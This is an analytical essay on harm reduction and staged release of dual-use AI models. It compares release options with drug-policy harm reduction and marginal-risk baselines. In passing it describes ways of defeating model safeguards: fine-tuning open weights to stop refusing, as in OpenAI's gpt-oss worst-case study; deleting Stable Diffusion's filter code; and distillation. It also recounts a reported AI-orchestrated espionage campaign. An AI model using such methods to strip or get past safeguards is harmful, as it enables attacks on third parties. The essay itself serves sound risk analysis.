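# Harm reduction and staged release of dual-use AI models, and their ethical limits

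## Dual-use models and the ways of releasing them

A dual-use AI model has capabilities that serve both legitimate and seriously harmful purposes. Its developer must decide who may use it, when, and under what conditions, usually knowing that some users will do damage. Developers often still defend release by appealing to harm reduction, a type of policy that lessens the damage an activity does without requiring people to give up the activity to benefit from the policy. The strength of that argument depends heavily on what the developer releases and to whom.

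The ability to find software flaws illustrates the dual-use problem well. Large programs contain unnoticed mistakes, some of which let an outsider take control of the machine running the program. Someone who knows where a flaw is and what input triggers it can write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, or an exploit, a working attack. Security researchers also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is real and show how urgently it needs repair.

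UA.News' *AI finds longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which retells an article in TIME, describes a 2026 case in which AI found flaws in PHP, the programming language on which WordPress and much of the web run. In early August, a researcher at the security firm Wiz set an AI agent to check whether a known weakness in WordPress would also work against Drupal, another system for building websites. It did not, but after eight hours the agent's results included a flaw in PHP. Researchers at Calif, a firm that works with OpenAI, separately used AI to find a related flaw, and about 15 people then worked for several weeks on a fix. Details began to spread before the planned date, the PHP developers brought the patch forward to October 21, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work.

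Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and eventually millions, according to Reuters' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. Accounts conflict on how many succeeded. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* cites the PHP Foundation, which had seen no successful attack, and Amazon, which spoke of broad exploitation.

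A patch also helps attackers. Anyone can compare the code before and after it, work out what was wrong, and build an attack that works on every machine that has not been updated. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* describes a fix as setting a timer for its own exploitation. Laurente-Ticong's *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (2026) reports that by November Google had found an AI framework designed to analyse patches and generate exploits from them. A developer therefore cannot cleanly release the defensive half of this capability and withhold the offensive half, because a finding becomes defensive or offensive only when somebody decides what to do with it.

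### Misuse and uplift

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The harm must be intended, so the term excludes damage that a model does without anyone asking for it. It also excludes the publication of Calif's video, which contributed to the wave of attacks but was accidental. The misuse was committed by whoever used AI to rebuild the exploit and attacked other people's servers with it. Anderljung and Hazell admit that people disagree about what counts as harm, and they keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise, which presumably include breaking into a hospital's computers.

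Uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to carry out a harmful task, compared with the other tools available. The PHP flaws give a rough idea of it. An outside audit in 2024 had already touched on one of them, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The PHP team knew of no way to use it to take control of a server, could not agree on a fix, and let the work stall. Two years later, researchers with AI tools found a way. The step from a known weakness to a working attack is roughly what the tools contributed, though human expertise also played a part. Calif relied on it too, and Wiz's specialists needed several more days to understand and reproduce what their agent had found. A novice with the same output might have got nowhere. Uplift therefore has to be stated for a particular kind of person and a particular task. A model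 might greatly help a competent intruder and hardly help a beginner, or it might help the beginner more because the expert already knows everything it can supply.

### From no release to downloadable weights

Much of the vocabulary for release comes from two works. One of them, *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), starts from the observation that a trained model is both information and a tool. The information is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that people can copy and inspect. Publishing the file gives away both the information and the tool. Under structured access, the developer typically keeps the file on its own servers and lets people use the model remotely, within limits the developer sets.

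Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same result by publishing only part of the information. Users need a certain amount of information to run a model at all, and once they have it, they can run the model for any purpose. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users could not run it until they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction.

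*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides release into six levels instead of just "open" and "closed": fully closed, staged, hosted, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside research and auditing easier but make the model harder to control. A division into five options is more useful for the narrower question of what a developer can still change after release.

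The most restrictive option is for the developer to release nothing and let nobody use the model. The developer can still retrain the model, delete it or decide to release it later, and would lose control of that decision only if someone stole the weights. The drawback is that defenders learn nothing from the model.

Internal use keeps almost all of that control, and it can still benefit people who never use the model. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The company also sent the maintainers of Linux 304 critical findings with proposed patches. These figures come from OpenAI, and the same model helped it develop working exploits for 948 Linux flaws. The developer can stop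 or change internal use at any time, though it cannot take back a report it has sent. However, its staff can examine only so many programs, and internal use provides no outside check on what the company does with a capability that only it has.

The developer can instead admit selected partners, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, which gave chosen defenders early use of a model skilled at finding software flaws. As long as the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a partner, narrow what partners may do, or add safeguards quickly, though partners can still share a login or a screen. The developer has much less control if partners receive the weights themselves, because one careless or disloyal recipient can spread them. For this reason, Solaiman calls the gating of downloadable models unreliable. Delaying the release of weights also carries a risk. In 2022 Stability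 AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

Public access through a hosted service lets anyone use the model while the developer keeps the weights. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its outputs, limit how many queries a user sends, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model. In June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, as O'Brien reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). However, users keep what they have already obtained from a withdrawn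 model, such as a working exploit. They can also train a new model on the old one's outputs, which is called distillation, and OpenAI says it is seeing more groups attempt this.

A developer who makes a model's weights downloadable gives up nearly all of these powers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that such models come with "no undo button", because anyone can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely and a licence that forbids misuse is hard to enforce. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. This permanence is one of the main objections to releasing the most dangerous models. Shevlane's remark that AI is dual-use on two levels matters most with downloadable models. People can put a model directly to good or bad use, and they can also modify a model built only for good uses so that it serves bad ones. The modification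 can be trivial. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

The five options are ordered by control, not by danger or reach. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a model is available from whether people can use it in practice. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, needed at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, while a hosted chatbot requires no special hardware or skill. A popular hosted service may well attract more would-be criminals than a downloadable model of that size. But cost is a weak barrier, because people can rent the chips, and smaller models distilled from strong ones already ran on personal computers in early 2025. The lasting difference is that a host can see how its model is being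 used and intervene.

### When, and to whom

In a staged release, the developer makes a model, or successively stronger versions of it, available to more people over time. In a restricted release, only selected users get the model or its most dangerous functions. A developer can use either method without the other. OpenAI staged its 2019 release of the language model GPT-2, putting out four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Google's image-analysis service, one of Shevlane's examples of restricted release, recognises the faces of only a fixed set of celebrities, and Google limits which customers may use the feature.

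The launch of GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 was both staged and restricted. OpenAI first released the model to a few customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work, and said all approved Daybreak Red customers would get access over the coming weeks. It announced no stage beyond that group. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the restriction to concern that the model could supercharge attacks in the wrong hands. In June, OpenAI had instead used restriction as a stage in releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, limiting the model to customers approved by the Trump administration and presenting this as a short step towards wider availability.

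Solaiman's gradient lists staged release as a separate level between fully closed and hosted. This placement is awkward because a staged release moves along the gradient and may end at any point on it. Separating the question of when a model is released from who can use it also makes it easier to ask what each precaution is for. A delay helps only if someone uses the time to learn or fix something, and a restriction helps only if the developer picks the right people.

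### From output to harm

A dangerous output leads to harm only through a series of steps, which Anderljung and Hazell call a "Misuse Chain". A person first needs the capabilities for the misuse, and the model supplies only some of them. A hacker, for example, needs a target and a way to reach it as well as an exploit. The misuse then causes harm by some route, and society may then respond.

A developer can intervene mostly at the start, by deciding what the model can do, whom it serves and which requests it refuses. Defenders act later, by trying to block attacks. In the PHP case, Cloudflare switched on protective rules about nine hours before the public disclosure, including for customers on its free plan, while site owners installed the patch or shut down until they could. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, so the flaws disrupted services whether or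 not anyone broke in. Police and courts act later still, but they need not wait for damage, because the law often punishes attempts. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer network can bring up to ten years in prison. Their success depends partly on the developer, because a hosted service can keep records that help investigators trace an output to a user. An attacker who runs downloaded weights on a private machine leaves no such records and can remove the model's refusals, so defenders and police have to make up for the loss of those safeguards.

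Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene late in the chain, because more is known by then. A question about the best way to hack a network could come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff, and the model's developer often cannot tell which. Refusing everybody stops some misuse and a good deal of legitimate work. They treat this as a tradeoff and express it as a product:

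Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The value ratio is the total harm of misuses divided by the total value of legitimate uses. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuses a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake, multiplied by how strongly it affects the misuses it catches compared with the legitimate ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is one misuse for every thousand legitimate uses, and that a misuse does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that completely blocks 60 per cent of misuses and 3 per cent of legitimate uses has a targetedness ratio of 20. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2, so the filter prevents twice as much harm as the value it destroys. If it blocked 12 per cent of legitimate uses, the result would be 0.5, and the filter would prevent only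 half as much harm as the value it destroyed.

In their view, restricting the capability itself is warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high and a targeted restriction exists. Toxic chemicals are one of their examples, because little can be done to limit the harm once an attack is under way. Software flaws are a more mixed case, because a patch is a cheap and effective remedy but protects only those who install it in time.

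None of these measures eliminates misuse. In May 2026 Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw that the software's makers did not yet know about (Rowe, *Google Reports a First*, 2026). In July, before the PHP disclosure, the record still favoured defenders. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them attack. But a percentage of flaws is a poor measure of harm, because it counts a flaw in PHP the same as one in an obscure program. A developer who releases a capable dual-use model, even to a vetted group, should expect that someone will eventually misuse it, and that the people harmed will often not be the ones who benefit. The ethical question is whether release can still be right when some misuse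 is certain.

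## What harm reduction means, and what carries over from drug policy

In the 1980s, HIV was spreading among people who shared needles to inject drugs. Some public health workers began giving out sterile needles, knowing that the recipients would keep injecting. This approach became known as harm reduction, and needle exchange is still its best-known example.

Taken literally, "harm reduction" would fit almost any drug policy, since a government that imprisons drug users can also claim to be reducing harm. Kleinig (2008), in *The Ethics of Harm Reduction*, cites a distinction that Wodak and Saunders drew in a 1995 editorial to avoid this confusion. "Reduction of harm" is any measure that lessens the bad consequences of drug use, while "harm reduction" covers only measures that do so without trying to interfere with the drug use itself. Kleinig's own, slightly different test is that people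 do not have to give up the risky behaviour to get the help. A needle exchange can therefore offer treatment, and its staff can hope that clients accept it, as long as those who refuse still get their needles.

The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on tobacco policy, adds that in this use the term describes an assumption that the behaviour may continue and a goal of lowering the total harm, not a result. It is usually impossible to tell from theory alone whether a given measure will achieve that goal. A developer can sincerely describe a release as harm reduction even if it ends up increasing the harm.

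### Which harms count

Kleinig rejects some supporters' claim that harm reduction is value-neutral, meaning that it takes no position on drug use and only applies what works. He argues that anyone who recommends a programme because it works must think the harm it prevents is worth preventing. People also disagree about what the harms are. Some believe that criminalising drugs damages civil liberties more than drug use harms anyone, while others worry most that free needles seem to condone drug use. Kleinig thinks supporters have to argue for the weight they give each harm, rather than treat it as a matter of opinion. He cites research suggesting that many American needle programmes failed because supporters defended them as science while opponents attacked them on moral grounds.

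Supporters generally concede that if a programme led many more people to take drugs, that would be a serious problem even if total harm fell. This concession is also hard to reconcile with neutrality.

Kleinig discusses four ethical questions that remain after deciding in favour of a programme. The most important for AI is which harms the sponsors count. In 2002 a report for the Australian health department defended needle programmes by comparing their cost with the cost of treating AIDS and hepatitis C, and found that they were well worth the money. Kleinig supported needle exchange but found this argument disturbing because it treated the suffering of drug users only as an expense to taxpayers. He thought it also distorted the service, because the government paid for what prevented expensive infections and took less interest in help with the addiction itself. A developer could make a similar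 mistake by counting only the misuse that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. It would then build safeguards against embarrassing outputs and neglect, say, fraud against people who never find out which tool the fraudster used.

Kleinig also asks whether a measure should be compulsory. He is wary of forcing adults to protect themselves, but he accepts that danger to bystanders can justify compulsion, as with bans on smoking in restaurants. He then asks whether an effective method is also acceptable. A wall-mounted needle dispenser is convenient, but people who use it may never meet the staff who could help them with other problems. Finally, he asks how staff deliver the service, including how they treat clients and whether they keep what clients tell them confidential.

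### The number of uses and the harm per use

MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, calculate the total harm of a drug by multiplying the average harm of a dose by the number of users and the amount each of them takes. The National Academies chapter credits an equivalent formula to MacCoun and Reuter's work of 2001. The number of users times the amount each takes is simply the number of uses, so the relation shortens to:

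Total harm = number of uses × average harm per use

Suppose people use a drug 100 times and each use causes 10 units of harm, for a total of 1,000. A safety measure then halves the harm per use to 5. If there are still 100 uses, the total falls to 500. If the measure makes the drug more attractive and uses rise to 150, the total is 750. At 200 uses the total is back at 1,000, and any further use makes it higher than it was before the measure. In general, a measure that removes a share *r* of the harm per use reduces total harm only while uses stay below 1/(1 − *r*) times their original number. A 25 per cent increase in uses cancels out a measure that removes a fifth of the harm per use, but it takes a tenfold increase to cancel out one that removes nine tenths.

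The two factors can affect each other. The National Academies explain that people may start, continue when they would otherwise have quit, or relapse because the danger is lower. How often this happens, and whether it outweighs the benefit, depends on the case. Peltzman concluded in 1975 that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel the benefit. Later research mostly found more speeding but fewer deaths, and one study estimated that airbags cut deaths by 13.8 to 26.1 per cent. In a review of sex education, none of the 11 studies that examined how often teenagers had sex showed a significant increase.

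For a dual-use model, the calculation of average harm per use should count only misuses, and the benefits of legitimate use should be weighed separately. Suppose 100 misuses cause 10 units of harm each, and the developer then attracts 900 harmless uses. The average harm per use falls from 10 units to 1, but the total is still 1,000, so the victims are no better off. A developer who reports that a tiny and shrinking share of its traffic is harmful therefore has not shown that total harm is falling.

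Averages can also hide a few very bad cases. MacCoun and Martin note that drug harm is concentrated among the heaviest users, and AI misuse may be at least as uneven. If 95 misuses cause 1 unit of harm each and 5 cause 181 each, the total is again 1,000. A filter that stops only the 95 minor cases prevents 95 per cent of the misuse but only 9.5 per cent of the harm.

### The evidence from needle exchange

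Needle exchange lowers the harm per injection by making infection less likely. The main dispute is whether it also increases the number of injections or causes other harms. *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (Packham, 2022) summarises the earlier research, including literature reviews by the US General Accounting Office in 1993 and the World Health Organization in 2004. Studies generally linked exchanges to less needle sharing and less HIV, and found no increase in drug use among existing users or in the number of new users. Results for hepatitis C were worse. Packham doubts that the studies in these reviews can establish cause and effect, because they were small and relied on drug users' own accounts of their habits.

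Her own study used official records instead. She identified 86 exchanges that opened in 79 American counties between 2009 and 2016, and compared changes in HIV diagnoses and drug deaths in those counties with changes in counties that had no exchange. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend if no exchange had opened. In her preferred analysis, HIV diagnoses fell by 15.4 per cent, or about one case per county per year. Deaths involving opioids rose by 21.6 per cent, or about three per county per year.

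If both effects are real, needle exchange in these counties made injecting less likely to spread HIV but increased the total harm. Packham suggests that exchanges make injecting cheaper and bring drug users into contact with one another, while few clients go on to treatment. At an exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1 per cent accepted a referral. The rise in deaths was largest in rural counties and after the arrival of fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as potent as heroin. The rise in deaths was also more consistent than the fall in HIV. All 105 versions of her analysis showed more opioid deaths, and 76 were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Most versions showed less HIV, but only 24 were significant even at the looser 10 per cent level.

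That does not prove that the exchanges caused the deaths. McKenna, in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real World Drug Environments*, objects that fentanyl reached different places at different times. If communities opened exchanges because fentanyl had arrived, deaths would have risen anyway. Packham checked that the two groups of counties had followed similar trends before the openings, and she allowed for changes that affected a whole state. Neither check rules out a sudden local change that led to both the exchange and the deaths. McKenna, who writes for R Street, a think tank favourable to harm reduction, also objects that the data leave out exchanges that closed. This seems a smaller problem, since Packham found only two closures, though she may have missed others. The data also do not show which exchanges supplied naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.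 This matters more, because an exchange that gives out naloxone might prevent deaths that one offering only needles would not.

McKenna accepts the HIV finding and thinks it may be too low, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention associate exchanges with reductions of up to 50 per cent. Researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz simulated funding cuts of 11 to 80 per cent for American syringe programmes and projected 39,600 additional deaths over five years in the worst case. But the projection depends on what they assumed the programmes do, so it cannot settle the disagreement with Packham. The benefit for HIV is fairly well supported, but the effect on overdoses is still uncertain.

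### How far AI release resembles drug policy

Whether harm reduction describes AI release depends on which activity people are allowed to continue. If the activity is using powerful models, release with safeguards fits the definition, because the public keeps its access even though some people misuse it. If the activity is misuse, the definition fits poorly, because developers demand abstinence. They forbid misuse and close the accounts of people they catch, whereas needle exchanges seek out people who inject drugs. Much of what developers do to limit misuse is therefore "reduction of harm" in Wodak and Saunders's sense, and the record of needle exchange is evidence about a different kind of policy.

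Another difference is that someone who injects drugs mostly risks their own health, while misuse of a model is aimed at other people, who have not agreed to the risk. The contrast is not absolute. MacCoun and Martin report that in a list of nearly 50 kinds of drug-related harm, none clearly fell on users alone, though they accept that the vast majority of incidents of drug use harm nobody else.

Much of the moral case for tolerating drug use does not carry over to the misuse of AI models, because the misuse harms other people. One reason to let adults take risks is that the risks are their own, and another is concern for the people taking them. *What Is the Point of Harm Reduction?* (Floris, 2025) argues that the state should treat its members as equals, and that harm reduction does this by taking drug users' basic interests seriously. A criminal who breaks into a hospital's computers has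 no comparable claim to help with the break-in. The justification for releasing a dual-use model has to come from what it does for legitimate users and potential victims.

Harm reduction can apply even to activities that harm others. Weinstock (2020) notes that people have extended the idea to many other practices, including domestic violence. There, the aim would presumably be to protect the victim. Similarly, in computer security, the protective rules that Cloudflare switched on before the PHP disclosure shielded websites without requiring any attacker to stop.

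When users and victims are different people, a lower total can also hide a transfer of harm. Some research on airbags found fewer deaths inside cars but more among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside them. Releasing a model that finds software flaws might have a similar effect if large companies used it to patch their systems quickly while small ones could not keep up. Successful attacks could fall overall but rise against the organisations least able to cope with them.

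Another difference is what the provider supplies. A clean needle replaces a dirty one and does not make heroin stronger, whereas a capable model can supply part of the means of attack. Prescription heroin, which Kleinig includes among harm reduction measures, is a closer comparison because the clinic provides the drug itself. But it is meant for people who already depend on heroin, and it replaces what they would buy on the street. Releasing a model resembles this only if misusers would otherwise have had an equally dangerous tool, and a developer needs evidence that they would.

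A needle exchange also did not create the drug and does not sell it. American exchanges get about 82 per cent of their money from public sources, according to Packham. An AI developer, by contrast, chose to build the model and usually earns money when people use it. Whether or not this makes the developer complicit in what those people do, it gives the developer a financial reason to believe its safeguards are good enough.

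In this respect, a developer is more like a tobacco company selling a less toxic cigarette. Such a cigarette might help smokers who would never have quit, but it might also keep others smoking. People who switched to low-tar cigarettes also tended to smoke them more intensively. The National Academies conclude that wrongly accepting a tobacco product as harm-reducing should count as a worse mistake than wrongly rejecting one. The same standard for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer. But a commercial interest does not make harm reduction impossible. Carmakers also profit from a dangerous product, and seat belts and airbags have saved many lives, although belts became standard in every new car only after a federal law required them.

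Clinics also have the advantage of meeting their clients. Staff at the exchange in Portsmouth knew which drugs clients said they injected and roughly where they lived, and staff who see the same person every week can notice when something is wrong. The developer of a hosted model sees only requests and an account, which may be in a false name. Releasing an open-weight model is like installing a needle dispenser that never runs out and that nobody can remove. Identity checks would bring a developer closer to a clinic's position, but they would take away some of the confidentiality that Kleinig considers part of good delivery.

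The results of an AI release are also much harder to measure than those of a drug program. Health authorities record HIV diagnoses and deaths, yet researchers still disagree about whether needle exchange increases overdoses. There is no comparable register of AI misuse. After the PHP disclosure, accounts conflicted even on whether any attack had succeeded. A developer who says a release has lowered total harm is claiming to know something that drug researchers struggle to establish with far better data. Harm reduction's comparison of total harms applies to AI too, but studies of needle exchange cannot show whether a particular release reduces harm.

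### A chatbot that answers drug users' questions

The analogy is much closer when the main danger is to the person asking. Suppose someone has already taken one sedating drug and asks a chatbot whether it is safe to add another. A clear warning, with advice on the signs of an overdose and when to call an ambulance, reduces the danger without requiring them to give up drugs. If the chatbot refuses to discuss it, they may turn to an online forum or a friend who knows less. The chatbot does not need to know who they are, because the question already contains the facts that call for a warning.

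A chatbot that warns against a drug combination and then suggests a dose gives the impression that someone has worked out the risk, which may be more dangerous than a refusal. It also cannot see that a user is struggling to stay awake, as a clinic worker could. A sensible policy would be to explain the dangers and give emergency advice, but refuse to recommend doses for dangerous combinations. This would still be harm reduction in Kleinig's sense, because people would not have to promise to abstain to get help, and help need not include everything they ask for.

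Such a user is not misusing the model. If they asked how to secretly drug someone else, some of the same pharmacology would be relevant, but the reasons for answering a drug user would no longer apply.

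## The argument for release and the choice of baseline

Developers who release a dual-use model despite expecting misuse usually defend the decision by comparing it with what would happen otherwise. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. People will misuse the capability whether or not this developer releases it.
2. Release with safeguards leads to less expected harm than any available alternative, once the developer counts the benefits to defenders.
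3. An agent may choose the available option with the least expected harm.

Therefore, the developer may release the model.

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, since they predict what people will do with and without the release. Premise 2 also depends on a value judgment, because adding up the harms requires deciding how a stolen customer database compares with a hospital that cannot admit patients. Premise 3 is moral, so data on misuse cannot establish it. People who think it matters who contributes to a harm and who suffers it will reject or qualify this premise.

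The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, and premise 1 serves to make premise 2 believable. If nobody could misuse the capability without this release, withholding the model would prevent all of the misuse, and release could hardly do better. But premise 1 gives premise 2 only limited support, because even if some misuse is inevitable, the release might still double it.

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because "any available alternative" includes waiting six months, admitting only selected partners, and hosting the model instead of publishing its weights. A developer who shows that public release is better than secrecy has ruled out only one alternative. Many defences of release also rely on a different argument, that the benefits to ordinary users outweigh a small increase in harm. That may well be right in a given case, but it is not a harm reduction argument, because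 it accepts more harm in exchange for those benefits.

### Evidence that people misuse released models

Developers' own reports leave little doubt that models are misused after release. The best-known case appears in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage operation using Claude Code, its programming agent, and attributed it with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in. Qasim (2025) reported in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

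There were other cases. Anthropic had already published a threat report in August 2025, and it published another in September 2026. Malpedia, an online catalogue, lists 37 labels for the 2026 report and one label of the same kind for the espionage campaign. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) cites similar OpenAI reports from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that people were using language models to produce phishing messages and exploits.

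These reports cover only the misuse that a company detected and chose to disclose, and they can hardly cover what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. The companies also have some interest in appearing vigilant. Anthropic begins its account of the espionage campaign by describing its safety measures as generally effective, a claim that outsiders can't easily check. There is presumably more misuse than the reports show, but we can't use them to estimate how much more.

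A more serious difficulty is that premise 1 concerns what would happen without the release, and a report of misuse describes only what happened after it. The espionage case can even count against the premise. The state-sponsored group could have used open-weight models, which no company can monitor or switch off, but it used Claude, a hosted model, and Anthropic eventually caught it. The group may have chosen Claude for convenience, but if Claude was much better at the job, Anthropic's release gave the group something it could not easily have replaced. A state intelligence service would probably have spied on some of these organisations anyway, but it is less clear that it could have targeted 30 of them with so little human labour.

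The evidence therefore supports a modest version of premise 1, that some people will misuse capable models and that withholding one model will not stop them all. It does not support the stronger claim that the same people would do the same damage even if the model were withheld.

### Marginal risk

To defend premise 2, a developer has to estimate how much harm a release adds or prevents. The usual measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to a stated baseline. Absolute risk is the total risk after the release, regardless of the baseline.

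The term became common in the debate about open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, summarises an earlier policy brief that suggested judging the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this suggestion into a procedure adapted from computer security. The analyst names a specific threat and the people likely to carry it out, estimates how much of this misuse already happens without open models, and describes the existing defences before looking for evidence of what open models add. The last two steps are to consider how easily defenders could adapt and to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

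Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, no attacker was known to have succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000. But users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people with no skill can use it.

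The judgement about software flaws, made in early 2024, rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using those tools to update their security practices, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In May 2026, Google reported that attackers had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The report makes it harder to assume that defenders will keep their better access or that the balance will stay stable, but it does not by itself show that open models were to blame.

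Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only unable to demonstrate an added risk on their own. The studies could not demonstrate the absence of added risk either, so a developer who cites a lack of evidence for it has not shown that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues also did not present their procedure as a complete rule for release. It provides no way to weigh the added benefits of openness against the added risks, leaves out what society loses when a developer withholds a model, and cannot address dangers nobody has thought of yet.

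Since then, developers have come to use marginal risk routinely in their decisions, but they measure it against different baselines. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found companies comparing a new model with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model, and competitors' models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical frequencies and past incidents to estimate the risk when attackers do not use language models, then calculates how much language models add. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets its risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Whether a model does so depends on what else the company considers already available, including rivals' models.

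*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews several developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with a world that already contains the most dangerous models on the market. The choice of baseline can affect the reported risk more than the model does. In an invented example, a kind of misuse causes 100 units of harm a year without AI, 140 with today's models, and 145 after a new release. The increase is 45 units against the first baseline and 5 against the second.

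| Baseline | Yearly harm in the baseline | Difference when harm after release is 145 |
|---|---|---|
| A world without AI | 100 | 45 more |
| Today's models | 140 | 5 more |
| The coming year if the developer withholds the model | 150 | 5 less |

The last row assumes that attackers are still learning to use today's models, so harm would rise to 150 without the release, but the new model helps defenders keep it to 145. All three differences can be correct at once. The figure of 45 measures the effect of AI as a whole on this kind of harm, and it would be unfair to blame all of it on the latest release. The figure of 5 isolates the release but leaves out the 40 units that came before it, and a long run of releases that each add 5 can add up to a large increase.

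Premise 2 compares future options, so the last row is the relevant one, though it is also the hardest to estimate because it describes a future year. It is also incomplete, because it leaves out restricted release. If the developer could reduce harm to 135 by giving the model only to vetted defenders, general release would cause 10 more units of harm than an available alternative. Premise 2 would then be false, even though general release would still be better than withholding the model from everybody.

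Other industries often set limits on absolute risk instead. In American aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. European transport regulation has a relative rule that a new system must be no riskier overall than existing ones.

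AI developers have some justification for relying on comparisons. Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of a disaster caused by AI misuse nearly as precisely as aviation demands, and GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed historical standard could hold back a developer that follows it while others continue with weaker safeguards. These are good reasons to measure marginal risk, but they do not show that low marginal risk is enough to justify a release.

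### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and published an estimate of what a determined attacker could do with the larger model. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often their models refused dangerous requests. Refusal rates are weak evidence about the safety of an open-weight model because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

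Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took the role of an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero and left its abilities intact. They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in competitions.

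OpenAI's researchers compared the results with those of three open-weight models from other companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

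In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though often by a small margin. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity it never outperformed o3, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network unaided. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI used this finding in its decision to publish the weights.

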